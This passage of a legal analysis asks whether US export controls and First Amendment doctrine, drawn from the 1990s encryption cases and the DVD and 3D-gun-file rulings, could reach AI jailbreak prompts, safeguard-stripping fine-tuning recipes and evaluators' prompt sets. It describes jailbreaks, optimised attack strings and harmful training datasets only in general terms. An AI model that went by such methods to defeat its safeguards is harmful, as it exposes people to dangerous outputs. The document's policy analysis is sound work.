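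Harvard Law Review finds further support in how the EAR treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. Giving a foreign person in the United States source code can be a deemed export, but giving that person object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can recover something like the source code from it. Object code is a complete working copy of the program, whereas a Fable 5 user gets only some answers, so it would be strange if providing the answers were a release and providing the object code were not. But the comparison only helps with users inside the United States, because sending object code to another country is an ordinary export. For users abroad, Anthropic's best argument is the cloud-computing advice.

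The order had a stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights than for covering ordinary foreign users. Both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review regard access to weights as the clearest case of releasing a model's technology. But a company may also need these employees to repair its safeguards. The second letter exempted them for Mythos 5 while ordinary foreign users were still shut out of Fable 5, so Commerce gave up part of its strongest legal claim before giving up its weakest.

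Commerce had two possible answers to the objection about release.

A rival company can distill a model by sending it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign developers, including DeepSeek, have extracted its models' abilities this way. Commerce could therefore argue that access gradually gives away what the model has learned. That argument might justify limits on suspicious bulk use, but an ordinary customer's questions reveal far too little to copy a model. Also, under the deemed-export rule, object code doesn't become source code just because someone could reverse engineer it.

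Rozenshtein applies to these models the argument that an answer can itself be controlled information, for example if it helps someone develop or use certain equipment and software for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. It also makes jailbreaks legally relevant, because foreign access may export controlled information if a jailbreak defeats Fable 5's filters, but not if the filters reliably stop such answers. But Commerce restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning particular outputs or related controlled items. It also restricted access before anyone knew what the answers would contain, although BIS had said that potential access is not a release.

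Harvard Law Review raises the exclusion for published information as a further defence. Anthropic has never published the weights, which seems to weaken this defence, but it becomes stronger if Commerce is right that using the model reveals its technology. Anyone willing to subscribe could use Fable 5, and information that anyone can get by subscription normally counts as published, so Anthropic had arguably revealed that technology to the public. Commerce could reply that Anthropic's terms of use restrict what customers do with the model's answers, and that the argument does not help Mythos 5, which was never on general sale.

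### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, California, uses Anthropic's models to build drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, DC, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime.

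MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, for much the same reasons as those above, and a second statute. The Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual form of judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion's most promising argument was therefore that Commerce had no authority over remote access.

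The other statute was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents use to impose sanctions. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it covers services more clearly than the EAR do. But the Berman Amendment, a speech protection in IEEPA, bars the government from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials". Legion argued that this protected Fable 5.

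An AI model's written answers look like informational materials in the ordinary sense of the words. Legion had difficulty using this argument because Commerce had cited the Export Control Reform Act, which contains no protection for such materials. The argument would matter most if the government's first theory failed and it had to rely on IEEPA instead.

The court did not decide any of this because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". BIS could send a similar letter to another developer, which would have no ruling from this case to cite in a challenge.

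### Congress and the November rule

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

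If the bill became law, Commerce would no longer have to stretch the word "release" to cover a chat with a hosted model. It would still have to show that the model is an item subject to the EAR. The bill would not affect a person who shares a jailbreak, since sending someone text does not give them remote access to anything.

The "remote access" in the title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) interim rule of November 2026 is access to chips. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says it wants to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries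 under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists requires a licence for access to a hosted model. A Chinese company that rents a large cluster in Malaysia to run an open-weight model may be affected, but a Chinese user who sends prompts to an American company's model is not. Even for computing power, BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, which are physical goods already on the control list. Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

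The rule is also easier to follow than the June letter because it depends on where a customer company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a data centre can usually find out, rather than on each user's nationality. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence, while Anthropic had to comply with the letter at once.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could handle AI models in a similarly open way by publishing a temporary 0Y521 entry with technical thresholds. Other developers would then know whether a model concerns the government before they release it. BIS had not published such an entry by early December.

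### Who needed a licence

The June order did not restrict the jailbreak itself, so the prompts were no more controlled after 12 June than before. Anthropic needed a licence before its own German engineers could use Fable 5, but the order did not stop Amazon's researchers from emailing their prompts to a colleague in Germany. Any demonstration code in their report might have raised separate questions.

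Acting against the provider makes sense for stopping misuse quickly, because switching off a model defeats every jailbreak of it, including unreported ones, while a control on one prompt leaves all the others available. However, everyone else loses the model as well. The person who wrote the posted prompt could trigger a similar order that cuts off millions of users, without needing a licence for anything she wrote.

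The same approach fails against the fine-tuning recipe because the open-weight model's developer can't switch off downloaded copies, and the published weights are outside the EAR. BIS could instead send the recipe's author a letter under section 744.22(b), requiring her to get a licence before sending her unpublished training script to a buyer whom BIS links to Chinese military intelligence. An unpublished script is software subject to the EAR even if it is not on any list. But BIS would first have to know about her and the buyer, and the requirement would stop applying to the script once she published it.

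The order was hardest on people like the evaluator. Even if her prompt set needed no licence, her foreign colleague could not have run it on Fable 5 while the order was in force. She would also have had a new reason to hesitate to tell officials about a jailbreak, because her report could have led to her losing access to the model she was testing.

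## The cryptography export cases

No court ruled on the June 2026 order, so the closest precedents for licensing prompts or recipes come from the 1990s, when three Americans sued over export controls on encryption software. Such software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Each man wanted to share source code, and the government told him he needed a licence.

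### How encryption became a munition

For much of history, secret writing was used mainly by governments and armies, and the Munitions List reflected that. By the 1990s, banks, companies and ordinary internet users also needed encryption, and cryptography was an active academic field. But the list still covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", which included programs that professors wrote for their students. The government feared that strong encryption would spread and leave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, unable to read what it collected.

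At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the ITAR to the EAR. The Commerce Department then wrote stricter rules for encryption software than for other software. Posting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export, and the exclusions for published software and fundamental research did not apply. Code printed on paper stayed outside the rules, although Commerce reserved the right to control pages that a scanner could easily read.

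### The Justice Department's warnings

Government lawyers saw a constitutional problem long before anyone sued. In 1978 President Carter's science adviser asked the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch, whether the ITAR could restrict cryptography research. The office's reply, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, concluded that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It suggested that the State Department write more precise standards for granting licences, and that the government take on the burden of going promptly to court whenever it wanted to stop a publication.

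The State Department tried to narrow the ITAR's coverage. The Justice Department reviewed that attempt in *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) and concluded that whether the revision was constitutional depended on the speaker's connection to the foreign user.

The government could require a licence from a company that agrees to help a foreign firm make arms. The lawyers relied on the 1978 case of Edler Industries, an aerospace company that sent technical data to a French firm after the State Department refused it a licence. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial but accepted that the government could control such help if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a military use. The advice is then part of a larger transaction that the government may regulate. The lawyers thought that courts would probably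 also uphold a licence requirement for advertising arms abroad, but that charging a fee for information does not make it advertising.

They reached the opposite conclusion about people with no link to a foreign arms maker, such as a university lecturer or an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home. Even if these speakers had reason to know that a listener could take the information abroad and use it to make weapons, requiring them to get a licence was presumptively unconstitutional, except in special circumstances such as a grave and immediate threat to national security.

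The person who wrote the posted prompt is in much the same position as the lecturer. The person who wrote the fine-tuning recipe would be too if she posted her files, but her position would be closer to Edler's if she agreed to strip the safeguards from a model for a foreign weapons programme. The evaluator works closely with a foreigner, but they are testing a model, not building a weapon, so the reasoning in Edler does little to justify requiring a licence for her whole prompt set.

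A companion opinion, the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, found similar problems in the Commerce rules. It added that the rules could cover far more conduct if they punished people afterwards instead of requiring permission first. A jailbreak law of that kind would avoid the objection to prior restraint, but it could be enforced only after the jailbreak had been released.

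### Karn's book and disk

In 1994 Philip Karn, a computer engineer, challenged the distinction between printed and electronic source code, which he considered silly. He first asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several strong encryption methods. Within three weeks the department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code. The department classified the disk as a defence article, and his last internal appeal failed in June 1995.

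Karn sued in Washington, DC, and lost on every claim. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belongs on the Munitions List. Karn had also argued that the code fell under the exclusion for public-domain information. The government replied that the exclusion covers only technical data, and that encryption software was itself a defence article. Richey found that reading reasonable. An agency can therefore weaken the exclusion by listing a text as an item in its own right, much as the EAR still do with some published encryption software.

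On the free-speech claim, Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the code. He treated the rule as content-neutral because officials objected to foreign targets encrypting their messages, not to any idea the code expressed, and he therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. Karn pointed out that foreigners could already find the code online. Richey declined to weigh that argument because he considered the value of the control a foreign-policy judgment for the president.

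This reasoning would help BIS, which could argue that it wanted to keep dangerous help from foreign users and had no interest in what a jailbreak expressed. A judge who followed Richey would not ask whether those users could write their own jailbreaks.

The distinction between book and disk would be harder to defend for a prompt. Richey called the distinction rational partly because Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. A reader can type out a printed prompt in a minute, or photograph the page and give the image to a model. Copying a long fine-tuning dataset from paper would take more effort, though software can do most of the copying.

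Karn appealed, but the government moved encryption to the EAR before the appeals court ruled. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without deciding the constitutional questions.

### Bernstein's Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle while a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a mathematical paper, in less than four printed pages of source code, and in English instructions that restated the code. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. It exempted the paper only after he sued.

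Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest a distinction in the ITAR that he thought absurd. The regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which are commonly used to turn data into a short string that does not reveal the original. Bernstein showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function. His code did not include the hash function and could not encrypt anything without one.

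Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Daniel Bernstein three times. She held in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the ITAR's encryption rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules, which treated encryption software more strictly than other software.

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision by two votes to one. The government argued that source code differs from a blueprint or a how-to manual because it can control a computer directly without telling the user anything. Fletcher (1999) answered in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. She also denied that a text loses its protection because it has a practical function. She wrote that computers would soon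 respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech.

A jailbreak prompt is very close to the spoken command Fletcher had in mind, because it is ordinary language that also makes a computer do something. She placed Bernstein's English instructions nearer the heart of the First Amendment than his code, which would support protection for the posted prompt and the written part of the recipe. The recipe's training script is source code, like Snuffle. Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code, the form a computer runs, so her reasoning offers less support to someone who posts an adapter made up of trained weights.

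Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics use encryption code to discuss ideas, but thought that most people who receive it only want to run it. He therefore considered exporting it to be usually conduct, and concluded that Bernstein could not challenge the rules as a whole but could still argue that they violated his own rights. Under Nelson's approach, a researcher who prints a jailbreak in a paper might win, while someone who posts a jailbreak prompt might lose because most readers will paste it into a chatbot without studying it. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the deciding vote, joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

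### Why the licence was a prior restraint

Fletcher's objection was to the way Commerce ran its licensing. She did not hold that the government could never control encryption code.

Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave them no narrower criteria. An author who depends on an official's goodwill has an incentive to drop a sensitive subject or avoid criticising the agency, even if the official never abuses the power. Fletcher cited a National Research Council report in which software vendors admitted to having this incentive. The government compared its rules to a law requiring building permits, which an official could also misuse against a newspaper. Fletcher replied that a building official rarely has the chance to do this, whereas the encryption rules regularly subjected scientific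 writing to a censor's review.

She then tested the procedure against *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made cinemas submit films to a board of censors. The Court required three safeguards:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
- The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove the case there.

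Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". No court could review the final decision. The rules therefore lacked the first two safeguards. Supreme Court justices had disagreed about whether the third applies to every licensing system, but Fletcher did not have to settle that question because failing the first two was enough.

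### What a new licensing scheme could cure

BIS could set the deadlines itself. It might give officials ten days to decide on an application to publish a text, and treat silence as approval. A ten-day wait would matter little to a fine-tuning recipe's author. But it could be longer than a posted jailbreak prompt keeps working, since the developer of a closed model might block the prompt sooner.

Congress would have to pass a law to subject licensing decisions to ordinary court review, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from it. An author can still sue under the Constitution, as Karn and Bernstein did, but both of their cases lasted years. Congress could instead require BIS to go before a judge within days of refusing a licence and prove its case, as the Office of Legal Counsel suggested in 1978.

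Limiting officials' discretion would be the hardest part. For the recipe, BIS could test whether harmful answers exceed a set threshold, and the result would stay the same because the open-weight model does not change. A standard for prompts would have to account for models that developers patch every week. Vague criteria would also undermine the other fixes because, as Fletcher noted, court review means little when the rules leave the decision entirely to the official.

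The government might argue that it does not need all these safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city can require permits for large events in its parks without following *Freedman*, because the permit did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The Court still expected clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court. But an official who licenses jailbreaks has to read each one and predict what a model will do with it, which is much closer to the film licensing in *Freedman*.

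Perfect licensing procedures would not settle whether the government may ever refuse a licence. Fletcher avoided that question. She did not decide whether the encryption rules were content-neutral, and the government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would immediately endanger national security.

### Junger's website

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to the class. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. It allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled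 software.

A trial judge ruled against Junger, finding that what encryption code does overshadows what it expresses. The Sixth Circuit reversed the decision in April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment "protects" source code, meaning that the amendment covers it and the government had to justify its rules. Junger had not yet won.

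Martin thought a court should consider the code's function when it weighs the government's reasons. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will materially reduce them. He accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found the record did not settle whether it did in this case.

That demand for evidence is the main difference from *Karn*. If BIS tried to license jailbreaks, a judge following Martin would want to know what a recipient gains from one, and whether controlling Americans would help when people abroad write jailbreaks too. BIS might be able to answer those questions for a rare jailbreak that took an expert team weeks to find, but it would struggle to do so for one that an attacker could replace for $58.

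### How the cases ended

The rules that let authors post encryption source code with only a notice to the government took effect on 14 January 2000, before any of the cases reached the Supreme Court. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, attribute the change to a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, which the industry felt it had won. The lawsuits were only part of the pressure on the government.

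Karn let the court dismiss his case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that for practical purposes he "got everything" he wanted, though this was less satisfying than winning in court.

Bernstein's victory had already lost its legal force in September 1999, when Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges could rehear the case. The new rules came out before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein continued his challenge, but in October 2002 the government told Patel that it would not enforce several parts of the rules, according to a press release in McCullagh (2002), *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. She later dismissed the case because the dispute was no longer concrete enough to decide. A commentary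 in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* criticizes the government for habitually promising not to enforce a rule as written, after which the challenge to the rule collapsed.

The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the district court to consider the new rules, and no appeals court later decided whether those rules were constitutional.

People often claim more for these cases than the judges decided. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein, invoked the 1990s principle that "code is speech" when it criticised the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. *Junger* supports that principle, but it binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and it concerns source code, not access to a hosted model. Fletcher's opinion is not precedent anywhere, though other judges can adopt her reasoning if it persuades them.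 The Third Circuit has since held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code.

No appellate ruling that still stands therefore settles whether the government can require an export licence for source code.

### Requests instead of licences

The NSA has also tried to slow the spread of cryptography research by asking researchers to cooperate voluntarily. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that an upcoming cryptography conference might violate the ITAR. The dispute that followed led universities and scientific societies to form a study group with the agency. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. George Davida, a computer scientist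 who had received a secrecy order on one of his inventions, dissented.

Such a system avoids the *Freedman* problem because nobody needs permission to publish. But it depends on researchers being willing to identify themselves and listen to the agency. The evaluator might well agree to it, but the person who posted her prompt straight to a forum probably would not.

The NSA reportedly made a similar request in late 2026, this time to companies. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times account that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google had also told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind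 encryption, and that it was unclear whether all the companies paused. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the results. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA then disputed these accounts.

In a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, but argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

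Anthropic had been more open earlier in the year. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks discovered by AI, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk.

The companies had good reason to keep the December findings quiet, because they were still moving their own systems to newer encryption and expected to finish in the first half of 2027. A voluntary delay can give everyone else time to switch too, and it can start at once, without a control-list entry or a definition of the dangerous text.

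However, an informal request has no deadline to enforce and no refusal to appeal, and outsiders may never learn of it. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private parties to suppress speech but may not coerce them into it. Nobody has produced evidence that the NSA threatened either company. Still, Anthropic had lost its two newest models for 18 days that summer under an export order, and that experience could make even a polite request hard to refuse.

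### How far the analogy with encryption goes

Encryption code mostly protected its users, stayed useful for years, and was the normal way for cryptographers to express their ideas. The running examples share these features to different degrees.

Fletcher pointed out that encryption could give ordinary people back some of the privacy they had lost to electronic communication. In the 1990s the government was therefore restricting a tool with many harmless users to keep it from a few foreign targets. Only the evaluator's prompt set is meant to protect. The posted prompt and the recipe remove a protection, although a developer can learn from the prompt. This difference from encryption doesn't decide whether the First Amendment applies, because the amendment also covers much dangerous speech, but it makes the government's reasons for controlling the prompt or the recipe easier to defend than its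 reasons for controlling Snuffle.

Of the three, the fine-tuning recipe is most like encryption code in how long it stays useful, because developers cannot patch models that people have already downloaded. The jailbreak prompt may stop working while its author waits for a licence to post it. An official might welcome that delay, but it would also keep independent researchers from checking the jailbreak before the developer changed the model. The evaluator's questions stay useful until they leak into training data or become too easy for new models.

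The third feature matters most for coverage. Bernstein won on it because he filed statements from cryptographers and programmers explaining that they use source code to communicate, and the government offered nothing to rebut them. The recipe's author could probably do the same, because machine-learning researchers routinely share scripts and datasets so that others can check their results. The posted prompt's author would not need an expert to show that people can read it, but she might have trouble showing that she was communicating an idea and not just handing readers a tool, especially if she posted it without explanation.

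Bernstein's argument fits the evaluator best. She is a researcher sharing her work with a colleague, and Fletcher held that cutting an American speaker off from a foreign audience raises the same First Amendment concerns as cutting her off from a domestic one. But if her marking key contains unpublished details about making a toxin, the government has a stronger reason to control it than it had to control Snuffle.

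## When working instructions count as speech

Bernstein, Karn and Junger wanted to share encryption code with people who could read it. Many people who copy a jailbreak prompt or a training script barely read it, because they only want a machine to act on it. A court has to decide whether the First Amendment covers such text before it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it.

Two federal appeals courts have looked closely at this issue since the encryption cases. In 2001 the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked DVDs, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit considered files for 3D-printed guns. Both held that the First Amendment can cover code, but the Third Circuit made coverage harder to establish.

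### The DVD case and its three audiences

Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. A program called DeCSS removed the encryption, which let people copy films and send them over the internet. Eric Corley, who ran the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS on its website and linked to other sites that offered it. The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids distributing technology for bypassing such protections. A trial judge barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, and he appealed.

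In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit distinguished three audiences for a program:

- **The computer.** A command to a computer is never speech in the constitutional sense.
- **The user.** What a program tells its user may or may not be speech. A year earlier the same court had considered Recurrence, software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers told customers to obey it "with no second-guessing". The court held that the software's instructions, as sold, were not speech, although they were in words.
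- **Other programmers.** Code that gives information to people who can read it is speech.

Corley won on the question of whether the First Amendment covers DeCSS, because programmers could learn from the program. The judges applied this reasoning to object code as well as source code, since the evidence showed that experienced programmers can read both. They compared a program to a recipe, which is still speech even though the cook needs an oven.

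Corley lost the case because DeCSS was also a tool. A cook has to understand a recipe, decide to follow it and do the work, whereas a user can run a program with one click. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. The government can ban keys that open jail cells, even if some have slogans engraved on them, because the ban concerns what the keys open. The copyright law likewise concerned DeCSS's ability to decrypt DVDs, regardless of what a programmer might learn from the code. The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban. Corley had not suggested any way to share the ideas in the code without also giving the tool to everyone.

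The trial judge was more careful about links, since people might stop linking to a site if they could be liable for everything on it. He required clear and convincing evidence that the person knew the program was on the other site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and created the link to spread the program. The Second Circuit upheld the order without deciding whether the test had to be that strict. A similar test would protect a journalist who links to a forum without knowing that someone has posted a jailbreak there.

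Like a jailbreak, DeCSS defeats a protection someone else put in place, which makes it a closer precedent than Bernstein's encryption code. A government lawyer could accept that the First Amendment covers the posted prompt and still argue, as in *Corley*, that the law regulates only what the prompt does to a model.

### New Jersey's law on gun files

In July 2018, just as the federal settlement over the Liberator files was about to take effect, New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable-gun files for use by the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design files and other "code or instructions" stored and displayed as a digital model, if they "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun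 or a gun part. Unlike an export control, it applies when one American sends a file to another.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged the law. After years of litigation over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the Third Circuit unanimously ruled against them on 12 February 2026.

The challengers argued that all computer code is speech. Krause, who wrote the court's opinion, held that judges cannot assume the First Amendment covers code, because code is "inherently functional". Anyone invoking the First Amendment must show that the specific use of the code that the law restricts involves communicating ideas. If the code is purely functional, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, the First Amendment does not apply.

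This openly departed from *Junger*, in which the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score. Krause replied that a score has no purely functional use, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach someone how to do it, but that does not make the robbery speech. The Second Circuit had already answered a similar argument by Kerr in *Corley*. The judges wrote that a padlock also shows people how it works, but only code does so in a notation that people can read.

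The challengers also argued that their files were covered because they contained information. Krause compared the files to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products although they are full of information. She cited a 1991 Ninth Circuit case in which readers of a mushroom guide fell seriously ill after relying on it and lost their claim against its publisher. The court said that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, but that the book was pure thought and expression. The written explanation in the fine-tuning recipe resembles the mushroom guide because readers have to understand it before they can use it.

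Krause listed five considerations for deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

She did not rank them or say how many must favour the speaker.

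The challengers' separate claim that the law was too vague also failed. They argued that a file one programmer can use to print a gun may be useless to another. Krause answered that the law covers only a narrow class of digital design files, and that the test is whether a file can program a printer to make a gun, regardless of the programmer's skill. Prosecutors must prove that the file can do this beyond reasonable doubt, which resolves close cases.

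A law against sharing text that "may be used to bypass a model's safeguards" would be harder to defend on this ground. Prompts have no special file format, so the law would have to distinguish them from other writing only by their effect, which patches can change.

The Third Circuit never applied its five factors to a gun file. The complaint listed file formats and mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator, but did not explain which files the law restricted or what they communicated. Some of the files it described, such as text files about federal gun laws, were plainly outside the law. The trial judge had given the challengers a chance to add the missing facts, and they had declined. The appeals court therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether gun files are speech, or whether the law would be valid if they are.

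The ruling gives both sides some support. *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from Everytown Law, a gun-control group whose lawyers supported New Jersey in the case, applies the court's reasoning fully to functional code for printing guns. Its title goes further than the decision, which left that issue open. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided judges find it expressive enough.

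### The test in Florida and the Supreme Court petition

A federal judge in Florida used the new test within about two weeks. California's attorney general had sued CTRLPEW, a Florida company that publishes and links to guides and design files for printable guns. The company responded with its own suit, claiming that California was suppressing its speech, as Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reported. On 27 February the judge called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive", adopted the five factors and denied temporary relief because the complaint lacked the facts needed to apply them. This account of the ruling comes from *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), in which Defense Distributed's lawyers ask the Supreme Court to take their case.

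CTRLPEW then rewrote its complaint to fit the test. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) calls the designs "digital sculptures" and stresses that they contain no commands for a machine. To print one, a user needs separate software and has to choose the material, temperature, orientation and other settings. The complaint alleges that most users only view the models on a screen, rotating them and searching for hidden jokes. One example is a pistol frame decorated with hearts and a cartoon of Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro that mocks his views on gun serial numbers.

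The decorated pistol frame is expressive, as is a skeleton key with a slogan on it. Under *Corley*, a state could accept that the decoration is speech and still restrict the file because people can use it to make the frame. The person who posted the jailbreak prompt could likewise add a political joke to it. A judge following the Third Circuit would look at the use that the law restricts, so the joke might not help her much.

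In their petition, filed on 10 August 2026, Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered function at the wrong stage. Threats and incitement also have practical effects, but courts treat them as speech and then ask when the government may punish them. The lawyers want courts to treat code the same way, as in *Junger*. They also object that a publisher of an unfamiliar technology would have to include expert-level detail in a complaint before the case reaches the stage of gathering evidence.

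The lawyers are right that the Third and Sixth Circuits disagree, but their claim of a broader consensus behind *Junger* is weaker. In the D.C. Circuit case they cite, nobody disputed First Amendment coverage, and *Corley* itself held that some communication through code is not speech. The burden they complain of is also hard to judge from their clients' case, because the clients declined to add the facts that might have satisfied the test.

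New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. According to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The docket had no further entries at the start of December. The request suggests that at least one justice thought the petition deserved a closer look, but the Court turns down most petitions even after requesting a response. The petition also raises the question of whether the case should have gone back to Texas, and the Court could take the case to decide only that question.

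### Five kinds of text under the five factors

The Third Circuit wrote its test for computer code. A judge could reasonably decide that the test doesn't apply to a paragraph of English and treat the posted prompt as ordinary speech. But a government defending a jailbreak law would try to use the test, and the results would differ for different materials.

| Text | Technical form | Usual use | Main audience | Main purpose | What a reader learns |
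|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-English jailbreak | Ordinary prose | Readers paste it into a chatbot, and some study it | Forum readers, then a model | To work, and sometimes to show a weakness | One way to get past a model's safeguards |
| Optimised string | Characters chosen by a search program | People or programs add it to a request | A model | To work | Almost nothing |
| Training script | Source code | Programmers run, check and adapt it | Programmers and a computer | Both to work and to explain | How the retraining works |
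| Harmful dataset | Questions and answers in prose | Software processes it in bulk | Mostly software | To change a model's behaviour | Whatever the answers explain |
| Trained add-on weights | Numbers | Users load the file with a model | Software | To work | Very little without special tools |

The plain-English jailbreak has the best claim on form, since anyone can read it. Its weak points are its use and purpose.

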